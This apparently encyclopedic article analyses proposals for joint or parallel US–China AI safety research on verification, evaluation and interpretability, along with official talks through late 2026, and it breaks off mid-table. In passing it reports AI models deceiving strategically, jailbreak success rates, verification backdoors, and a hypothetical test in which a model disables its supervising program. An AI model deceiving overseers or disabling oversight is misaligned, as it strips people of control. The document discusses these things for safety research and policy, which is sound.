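# Proposals for joint US–China technical research on AI safety

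## What is proposed, and where official relations stand

Technical AI safety research uses computer science, engineering or mathematics to make AI systems safer or to check whether they are safe. The United States and China are the two leading powers in AI, and scientists and think tanks in both countries and elsewhere have proposed that they do some of this research together. Neither government has funded a joint program. As of early December 2026, the two governments talk about AI, have agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other, and have raised the idea of comparing how they test new models before release.

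Proposals differ in how closely the two countries should work together. Some would put researchers from both countries on the same projects, while others would have each country do its own research and exchange the findings. Opponents of both would share nothing, arguing that a rival can put safety findings to military or commercial use. The disagreement is partly about China and partly about the research itself, because some kinds of AI safety work would reveal much more than others.

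### What the research consists of

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines the field to include both technical work to make AI systems safe and technical methods that help governments govern them. This covers engineers working out how to detect an undeclared training run, but not officials comparing their regulations. Most of the proposals for joint US–China research concern verification, evaluation or interpretability.

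Verification means checking another party's claim about an AI system, its training or its hardware. Suppose a company declares that a data centre only answers customers' questions and is not training a new model. An inspector could pick jobs at random from the centre's logs, rerun them on a separate machine and see whether the results match. A mismatch would mean the logs are wrong. If the results match but the logged jobs account for only half of the chips' working time, the inspector would want to know what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The research problem is to design a check that is hard to cheat and does not reveal the company's model to the inspector.

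An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model fifty programs with known security holes and count how many it breaks into without help. A high count is evidence that the model has the skill, but a low count is ambiguous, since the model may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to bring it out. The quality of an evaluation is therefore limited by elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to get a model's best performance.

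Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. A language model converts each sentence into long lists of numbers while producing an answer. Researchers can record these numbers for thousands of true and false statements, then train a small program to identify the true statements from the numbers alone. If the program also works on new statements, they can use it to look for cases where the model asserts something that the program classifies as false. This would be a crude lie detector, and it would need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

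Some proposals also include shared protocols, which are agreed written procedures or standards, such as a common form for reporting test results. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperating in four areas of safety research and concluded that verification and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for rivals to work on together.

### Joint and parallel research

In this debate, people use "cooperation" for two different arrangements, which causes a good deal of confusion. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which several parties are "jointly pursuing shared goals", from coordination, in which the parties acknowledge a shared view or agree to pursue common goals "independently and in parallel". Scholars have not settled on these meanings, as Bucknall and colleagues admit, but the distinction is useful. Joint research, as the term is used here, is collaboration,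 with researchers from both countries working on the same project toward a shared result. Parallel research, in which each country does its own work on a common goal, is coordination.

Their example of collaboration is a joint safety research and testing exercise by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that tested AI models. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, signed by ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, who reaffirmed that they meant to guide AI toward good uses but undertook no joint work to do so.

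Parallel research can be done with or without an exchange of findings. For example, an American and a Chinese laboratory might each devise a test of a model's hacking skill, then either send each other the method or keep it to themselves. The work becomes joint when one mixed team writes the test, or when both laboratories run it on the same model and must agree on the result. An exchange can be limited to a document that each side has vetted, whereas a joint project puts people in regular contact and usually requires shared data, shared computers or both.

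Joint research in this sense already happens without any government program. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors and remained so, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Companies have done joint research too. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning. Supporters of joint work could cite the laboratory as evidence of its benefits, though sceptics could point out that it also strengthened China's technology industry.

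Bucknall and colleagues found that cooperation between the US and Chinese governments was much more limited than cooperation between the two countries' universities or companies.

### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

Diplomats use the term Track 1 for talks between governments and Track 2 for unofficial meetings of experts. What follows is Track 1.

AI first became a US–China summit topic in 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no joint statement or cooperation project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*; each side issued its own account. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which raised the misuse of AI, including by China. A Foreign Ministry department, supported by the science and industry ministries,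 led the Chinese team, which complained about American restrictions on China's AI sector. Both sides wanted to keep talking, but the meeting produced no research plan or budget.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi reached the first substantive agreement. The White House said, in a sentence quoted by Geopolitechs, that both leaders saw a "need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the agreement also rules out integrating AI into nuclear command systems, but the White House sentence does not go that far. On either reading, the commitment is about who orders the use of nuclear weapons. The sentence includes no provision for research or for either side to check the other.

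After Donald Trump returned to office, Washington showed little interest in reviving the Geneva format, and chip controls dominated the two governments' exchanges about AI. That changed with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement at that point, as Geopolitechs noted, although Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had both spoken of the dialogue on television. Trump doubted that competitors could easily agree on guardrails, while Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices that would keep the most capable models away from non-state actors.

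So the May agreement was an agreement to talk, and its American supporters defended it as one. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument would hold even if the two countries never ran an experiment together.

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism that month, during an eighth round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, chaired the dialogue. The Geneva meeting two years earlier took place outside that mechanism.

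Xi's state visit to Washington followed directly, and each government then published its own text. Both appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House, using Trump's preferred term, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would discuss what the technology might offer and what dangers it might bring. China's State Council called it the China–US AI Dialogue. Both texts announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

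Neither passage mentions research or money. The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Trump had set low expectations before the summit, writing that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

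Bessent came closest to the subject of technical research on 10 November, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Evaluation is one of the fields that the proposals name, and this was the first time in this sequence that a senior official of either government explicitly put it on the agenda. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, the exchange would be coordination, because each side would keep testing its own models by its own methods and tell the other something about how. In the remarks that the press reported, Bessent named no institute or budget for the exchange, and he said he expected it without saying that the two countries had agreed to it.

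Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken at face value, this extends the Lima commitment from nuclear weapons to major military operations.

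There are reasons to be cautious about the agreement. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Verification research might one day help to check such a promise, but nobody in Shenzhen announced any such research.

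The Chinese readout did include a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which also reported that the meeting brought no major breakthrough. The pledge included no specific project or funding, and it came in the same week that Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

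### The November round

It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, dated it to 27 November and described the two teams settling the agenda and participants through the trade mechanism, in meetings in person and online. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue was still due that month. He argued that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

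By early December, no reports had emerged that the round was held or that either side had called it off. Xinhua reported the September dialogue promptly, in a story China Daily ran on 21 September as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the commerce ministry confirmed it three days later. By that rough comparison, a week without reports after 27 November hints at a postponement, though officials could also have met without publicity.

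Other contacts have continued. US and Chinese defence officials held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed unsafe military encounters in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China.

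Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The truce's expiry may matter as much as the summit, because the AI dialogue has no announced secretariat or treaty of its own. It is conducted through the trade talks, under the officials who lead them, and could end if the truce collapses.

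## The case for joint research on a short list of topics

Under the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects, each country's researchers would still work in their own country. Some scientists want joint teams as well. In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers met in Venice and called for international teams to build and test verification methods. Others have since made related proposals, mostly for a few topics rather than for AI safety as a whole.

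Their combined argument has four parts. An AI system built in one country can do harm in another, so each government has a stake in the safety of the other's systems. Some safety research would reveal little that could strengthen a rival. Large projects cost each country less when several countries pay for them. If the two governments ever want to check each other's promises about AI, each will have more trust in tools that its own engineers helped build.

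Only some of these reasons support joint research in particular. Cross-border harm is a reason to cooperate in some way, and low risk is a reason not to fear cooperating, but the two countries could cooperate by exchanging findings instead. Cost and trust are the reasons to put researchers from both countries on the same project. Trust matters more, because it would still be a reason if each country could easily afford the work alone.

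### Who has asked for what

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are Track 2 meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists, who sign a statement at the end of each. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first, near Oxford, in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

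In the first statement, which Russell's research centre, CHAI, publicised in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the signatories wanted governments to create an "international coordination process" for advanced AI. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines for developers, such as never building systems that replicate themselves autonomously or help people make weapons of mass destruction.

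IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in 2024, asked states to treat AI safety as "a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from their competition over capabilities. It called for special funds for research on methods that would let a state check a developer's test results and, later, another state's safety claims and its declarations of large training runs. It proposed independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail, and mechanisms on AI chips, with international collaborations to develop and stress-test these methods "to ensure global trust". The Chinese signatories included Yao, the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu. The Western signatories included Bengio, Russell, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Bowman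 of Anthropic.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was about AI systems that deceive the people who control them. Its signatories, as IDAIS lists them, included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, along with Yao, Fu Ying, Zhu Yibo of the AI company Stepfun and Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. They asked governments to require safety testing and proposed verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also wanted developers to make systems safe from the start instead of adding safeguards afterwards.

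A fifth meeting followed in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a call for states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and commit to coordinated prevention. In these accounts, the Shanghai and London meetings mostly called for coordination between governments, and the request from Venice is still the clearest one for joint research.

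The Singapore government has sponsored a parallel effort to agree on what researchers should study. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first Singapore Consensus in May 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the aim as identifying technical research areas that people broadly agree are valuable.

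A successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), appeared in July 2026. It uses the phrase "areas of mutual interest" for research that developers can collaborate on with minimal downside, such as certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It calls for the leaders of the AI powers to agree on both information sharing and research collaboration. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed as individuals. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes that test AI also did so, but the list of contributors includes nobody from their American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

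In November 2025, Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argued in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily that the United States and China do not need shared laws to cooperate on technical AI safety. He proposed joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) are more restrictive in their Foreign Affairs article, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. They want the two countries to discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities and build safeguards, but to keep their findings and specific tactics private. They call this collaboration, but most of it would be an exchange of methods, with some shared protocols.

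| Author | Date | Topic | Joint work or exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Venice | September 2024 | Verification methods, foundational safety research | Joint development and stress-testing |
| Bucknall and colleagues | April 2025 | Verification, shared protocols | Either, depending on the topic |
| SCAI | May 2025 | Technical AI safety research in general | A common list of priorities |
| IDAIS, Shanghai | July 2025 | Safety testing, verifiable red lines, safe design | Coordination through an international body |
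| Castro, summarised by ITIF | November 2025 | Incident reporting, red-team testing | Joint research as well as exchange |
| Knight and Singer | April 2026 | Test design, safeguards outside the model | Exchange of methods, shared best practices |
| IDAIS, London, summarised by Tsinghua University | 2026 | Cyberattacks, biological misuse | Coordinated prevention |
| Casper and Mindermann | July 2026 | Verification, risk standards, risk evaluations | Both |

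Interpretability is conspicuously missing from the list. The Venice signatories do not mention it, and it is not one of the four areas that Bucknall and colleagues assessed. Casper and Mindermann leave it out of their examples of mutual interest, although they want developers to keep models' written step-by-step reasoning readable, which is a related aim. It is also absent from the published summaries of the Shanghai statement, the London Declaration and Castro's article. Knight and Singer would exclude much of it, because they want approaches that need access to a model's inner workings to be "off-limits" on the grounds that they could reveal a company's proprietary methods. This concern applies less to models whose parameters anyone can download, since a joint team could study one without seeing anything secret.

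The table also makes the support look broader than it is, because several people worked on more than one of the proposals. Bengio convened the dialogues, co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Mindermann worked on both the paper and the Consensus. Singer also co-wrote the paper, and Saad Siddiqui, one of its two lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum. Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan signed IDAIS statements and helped steer the Consensus. The proposals are good evidence that a well-connected group of experts agrees across the two countries, but much weaker evidence of support outside that group.

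### Harms that cross borders

Knight and Singer observe that someone could use an AI model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid "regardless of whether that individual lives in Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". They cite US government research which found that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. When researchers used standard tricks to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's models gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models.

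These figures describe models from 2025, but the problem remains. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, which cannot be recalled once released. Casper and Mindermann estimate that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, a country that tests its own models carefully may still face attackers using a foreign model of similar ability within a year. According to Tsinghua University, the London signatories warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

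Xue Lan compared the situation to nuclear accidents. "Rival governments also don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries," he told Euronews (2025).

In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Kyle Chan doubts that the two governments share as many fears about AI as American safety experts assume. He writes that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social dangers, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the "wrong" things about Taiwan, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. They see superhuman AI as a distant prospect. Chan finds some overlap on cyberattacks and runaway systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has named similar subjects for the official talks: uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. A short list of joint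 topics would probably have to start with these subjects. The London signatories chose cyberattacks and biological misuse, which suggests that they had reached a similar conclusion.

Countries can still address a shared danger without doing joint research. Knight and Singer offer the example of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. International bodies then encouraged China to develop bioethical standards, and Beijing outlawed unauthorised editing of the human germline and required central government approval for research on human gene editing. At least on paper, many of its rules now match those in Europe and North America. The episode is good evidence that rivals can converge on safety rules, but they did so through criticism and legislation, without joint experiments.

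Sometimes the country that is ahead can simply share a safety technique, as the United States did in the 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for nuclear locks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a reliable way to stop an AI system from replicating itself without human approval might also be worth sharing, provided it revealed no sensitive information.

### Low-risk topics and shared costs

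Every proposal for joint work limits the subjects it covers. Bucknall and colleagues favour verification and shared protocols, and judged shared infrastructure and evaluations more challenging for rivals. Casper and Mindermann exclude sensitive intellectual property and compare the remaining work to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. Knight and Singer use the same comparison. It is helpful only up to a point, because aviation regulators can compel both manufacturers to meet common standards, while no authority can compel the US and Chinese governments to do so.

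A small, low-risk joint product already exists, a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, which have held twelve rounds of an unofficial dialogue on AI since 2019, published it in August 2024, according to Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), and updated it in January 2026. Li calls it a modest contribution, but it helps officials from each country understand what the other side means by terms such as "frontier model".

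Testing is harder to share safely with a rival. Knight and Singer try to solve this by separating how to run a test from what it contains. One of their examples is a wet-lab proxy study, in which people with varying expertise work in a secure laboratory on harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones, some with an AI model's help. Researchers then measure whether the help made them faster or more accurate than published literature would have. American and Chinese teams could discuss laboratory security and the choice of stand-ins, while each kept secret its methods for drawing useful answers from the model.

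Leaving elicitation out of the shared protocol would protect the most sensitive material, but two studies could then follow the same protocol without producing comparable results. Suppose an American laboratory finds that a model helps novices a great deal and a Chinese laboratory, following the same protocol, finds that it helps very little. The Chinese testers may have been worse at elicitation, but neither side could tell without seeing the other's methods.

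The argument about cost has a similar weakness. Some safety research needs a great deal of computing power because the models are so large, and Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared international cluster that could also serve as a trial site for verification tools. They cite the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project as cases of rivals pooling resources. But they consider infrastructure one of the more difficult areas for rivals. Writing protocols, one of the topics they consider most suitable, needs hardly any computing power, so pooling would save little there. Pooling does not guarantee efficiency either. They note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups are on track to outpace it.

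Castro argues that joint work reduces duplication, but some duplication is useful. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive strategically. Knight and Singer report that these findings closely resemble the assessments of leading American developers. Because the laboratory did its own testing, the similarity gives some confirmation of both sets of results, which a single joint study could not have provided. Knight and Singer also argue that cooperation is only as valuable as the technical capacity each side brings, and that China still lacks America's infrastructure for measuring catastrophic risks. If they are right, the United States would at first contribute more than it received.

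### When both sides have to build the tool

The best argument for joint research is about trust, and Bucknall and colleagues give the fullest version of it. They expect that trusted agreements between governments will depend on being able to verify every layer of technology and procedure. For example, a program that reports how many hours a data centre's chips have run relies on an operating system, which relies on the chips' built-in software, which relies on the chips themselves. Anyone who controls one layer can feed false figures to the layers above. The two sides should therefore cooperate from the lowest layer possible, which would also help make the tool compatible with both countries' equipment.

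There is little evidence that joint development builds trust. Bucknall and colleagues write only that it "could" advance mutual trust. They weigh the risks of cooperation and explicitly leave the benefits in each research area to later work. The Venice signatories assert the link in a single sentence.

An objection also follows from the same paper. A partner in a joint project could covertly insert what Bucknall and colleagues call "verification backdoors", flaws that would let its government fake compliance later. They suggest developing the tools in the open, with published code and substantial rewards for people who find flaws. But outsiders who can find a flaw hidden by a partner can also find one hidden by a sole author. Inspection may therefore be enough, without joint development, for anything that both sides can examine completely.

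A pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies that did not include China, gives this some support. The network used two software platforms, one British and one Singaporean, neither developed through international cooperation. Its members were friendly governments with little reason to suspect sabotage, so the exercise is only weak evidence of how rivals would act.

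The Open Skies Treaty is a closer match because it allowed rival militaries to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft for the visitors, and neither arrangement required the countries to design an aircraft together.

The inspector in the earlier example reruns a sample of a data centre's logged jobs to see whether the results match. Either country could supply the program that compares the results, since engineers on both sides can read the code and compile their own copy. But whoever picks the sample could steer the inspector away from incriminating jobs. To prevent this, each side can choose a secret number and lock it in, after which both numbers are revealed and combined to select the jobs. Either country could write the software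 for this step, but the two have to operate it together.

The machine that reruns the jobs is much harder to inspect. The host will worry that it leaks the model, and the inspector will worry that it reports false matches. Taking a chip apart to examine it destroys the chip and reveals little about the next one. The two sides could order many identical machines and each pick some at random to dismantle. Even so, each would want a say in the design from the start, so that it could reject any component it couldn't examine. Building the machine together would give them that say, which is a clear advantage over inspecting a finished product.

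Somebody must also decide how closely the results have to match, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on two kinds of chip. If the permitted difference is too small, the inspector will accuse innocent operators, and if it is too large, cheating can go undetected. Setting the limit properly takes experiments on both countries' chips, with skilled people trying to beat the system. If each country did those experiments alone and sent the other its figures, a government that intended to cheat would have a motive to send misleading ones. The stress-testing that the Venice signatories proposed would be most useful for setting this limit.

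Secrecy causes a further problem for evaluations. If a test is published, AI developers may train a model on its questions, sometimes by accident, which inflates the model's score. A good test of a dangerous skill could also guide someone who wanted to build that skill. Test developers therefore have reason to keep such tests private, but a rival cannot inspect a private test. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure environments that protect the privacy of test data, which might allow one side to run a test without reading it. Without something like that, each government would be least willing to share the tests for which joint construction would add the most trust.

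The choice of engineers also matters, because a government trusts a tool when people it already trusts have examined it. The researchers who attend unofficial dialogues may not be those people. In the United States, these researchers work largely apart from the experts who shape policy in Congress and the executive branch, according to Li's essay for China Focus. Chinese institutions are closer to the state, which gives their researchers more influence at home but makes Western colleagues wonder whether a co-author's views are independent. A tool built by American academics and state-linked Chinese engineers might therefore satisfy Beijing but not Washington.

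## The case for separate research with exchanged results

Supporters of a middle position want the United States and China to do their safety research separately and exchange selected findings, testing practices and definitions. Each government could then rely on its own scientists if a joint team would not satisfy both. The exchange Bessent expects would be a modest version of this. Think tanks and scholars in both countries have proposed fuller versions, and disagree mainly about how much technical material to include.

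### American versions

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his version of this approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, expects each government to reduce AI risks because its own national security requires it, whatever the other does. He treats binding agreements as a bonus. Exchanging results would make AI systems safer in both countries and show each government what the other is doing. Without that information, he argues, leaders will assume the other side is racing ahead with no regard for safety.

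Sheehan proposes that the United States and China share warnings about new threats and good practices for detecting and limiting dangerous capabilities. He especially wants them to share ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape its operator's control. The official dialogue would handle most of this, and Track 2 meetings would cover the less sensitive subjects.

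Sheehan would withhold techniques that mainly make models more capable. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The figures are only illustrative. Researchers have no common scale for safety or capability, so somebody would have to judge each technique. When the details seem too risky, Sheehan suggests falling back on broader discussion of testing.

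His Carnegie colleague Scott Singer would limit what the two sides share much as he did with Knight in Foreign Affairs. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) would let them discuss how to organise red teams, but not their prompting methods or the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. He wants the US government to work closely with AI companies so that officials do not accidentally give away trade secrets.

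RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, takes a stricter position in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). RAND considers it safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether, because many safety techniques can also make models more capable. It would withhold novel technical insights but exchange risk-management frameworks, lessons from running a government safety institute, and definitions of red lines, meaning levels of dangerous ability or behaviour that call for more concern.

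RAND also gives a reason to start talking before there is much to exchange. When the United States shared its nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, experts from the two countries already had a history of contact. The lack of such a history made it harder to share them with China and Pakistan. Even a routine meeting about incident forms could be useful later if it introduces people who will need to work together in a crisis.

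In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that experts could discuss without helping a rival. One danger they considered is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about building systems with more offensive or dual-use ability. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a rival learns, against a government's wishes, how capable that country's systems are. If a country became known for excellent AI-based cyberdefence, for example, its rivals might invest in more sophisticated attacks.

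Most of the subjects on their list concern how companies and governments manage AI, but some are technical, such as keeping AI systems safe when they interact, stopping a system from seeking too much influence and detecting unusual behaviour. Guest and Williams would even share the technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) evade oversight. They would not share techniques that also make models much more useful. Their analysis covers only what people say in the meetings, not the risk that attending makes participants easier targets for spies.

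The most open American proposal comes from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. Shortly before the September dialogue, its *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested five outcomes for the meeting. One was a joint declaration that the latest research on alignment and control is "an existentially important public good" that both countries should publish. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, while control research aims to keep them in check even if they don't. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone, as is the case with published research.

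The think tank argues that better alignment gives no country or company a lasting competitive advantage, and that hiding a good technique raises the risk that somebody else will build an uncontrollable system. It favors publishing only alignment and control research and, citing China's record of appropriating foreign intellectual property, supports guarding other American technology closely. Later that month the two governments agreed on the incident channel the think tank had also wanted, but announced no such declaration.

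RAND and the Center for American Progress disagree about the value of a short lead. RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important if AI progress becomes much faster. The Center for American Progress makes a claim about long-term advantage, which doesn't address RAND's argument.

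Publishing only alignment research could still help a rival build more useful systems. Guest and Williams, like RAND, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique that trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Companies published that method years ago, but a successor could raise the same problem.

### Chinese versions

Days after the September summit, Liu Chong proposed that the United States and China develop a common language for AI risk, according to a Korean report by 최, *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Under his proposal, the two countries would agree on how much independent action makes a system dangerously autonomous, which behaviour counts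 as a security incident, and when rising risk should lead developers to slow or stop training.

Liu says this would not require either country to share core technology or model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model, so sharing them would mean giving away the product. He also doubts that governments can set fixed red lines while the technology changes so quickly, and would rather adjust the response as the risk changes.

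Like the Center for American Progress, Liu wants some safety work to become a public good. But he means mature, widely applicable techniques, while the center wants the latest research published. Liu's version is easier for a cautious government to accept but probably less valuable, since a competent rival may already know a mature technique. He also says American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed to outsiders.

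Common terms would reduce confusion. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" on the new channel would mean a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash. Translation adds to the confusion. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

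Experts in the unofficial dialogue that produced the glossary have already done some of this work in parallel. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which runs the dialogue with Brookings, described it in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Chinese edition counts 14 rounds since October 2019, two more than Li's essay, and says that each institution published three reports of its own on AI terms. The first glossary took almost five years to appear. Governments would probably also be slow to agree on thresholds for danger, because a threshold commits them to more than a definition does.

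In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, sees room for the two countries to converge on evaluation methods, testing before release, incident reporting and the classification of risks. She proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare experience. She also suggests that the two countries notify each other of AI vulnerabilities and make their systems for marking AI-generated content work together.

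Xiao is more concerned about the researchers and does not list what should be withheld. She says they need online meetings or venues in third countries where they can compare methods and disagree without harming their employers or their chances of travelling later. She would also let them "jointly examine difficult AI safety questions", which comes close to joint research. She thinks the main obstacles are political, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

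In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, collected other views around Trump's May visit. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wanted to develop the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons into detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling risk, and thought mutually acceptable red lines would be key. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favoured exchanging incident reports, model-evaluation methods, red-teaming practice and techniques for detecting deepfakes.

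Concordia AI points out that these are not statements of official policy. Xiao writes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, so it is less clear what the Chinese government would exchange than what Chinese scholars would.

### How a test would reach the other country

Suppose an American laboratory wants to know whether its new model would disable a program that supervises it. The testers ask the model to free up space on a server and arrange for the supervising program to get in the way. The model disables the program in 4 of 200 runs. After the testers reword the task and give the model extra training, it does so in 60.

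The laboratory now has a description of the test, the software, a rule for scoring each run, the methods that raised the count, and the counts. The company and the US government have to decide which of these to send to China. None of the proposals discusses this test, so the table applies each one's stated limits to it.

| Proposal | What the Chinese laboratory would receive | What the Americans would keep |
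|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | The approach to testing, in as much detail as seems safe | Details that would mainly help someone build the behaviour |
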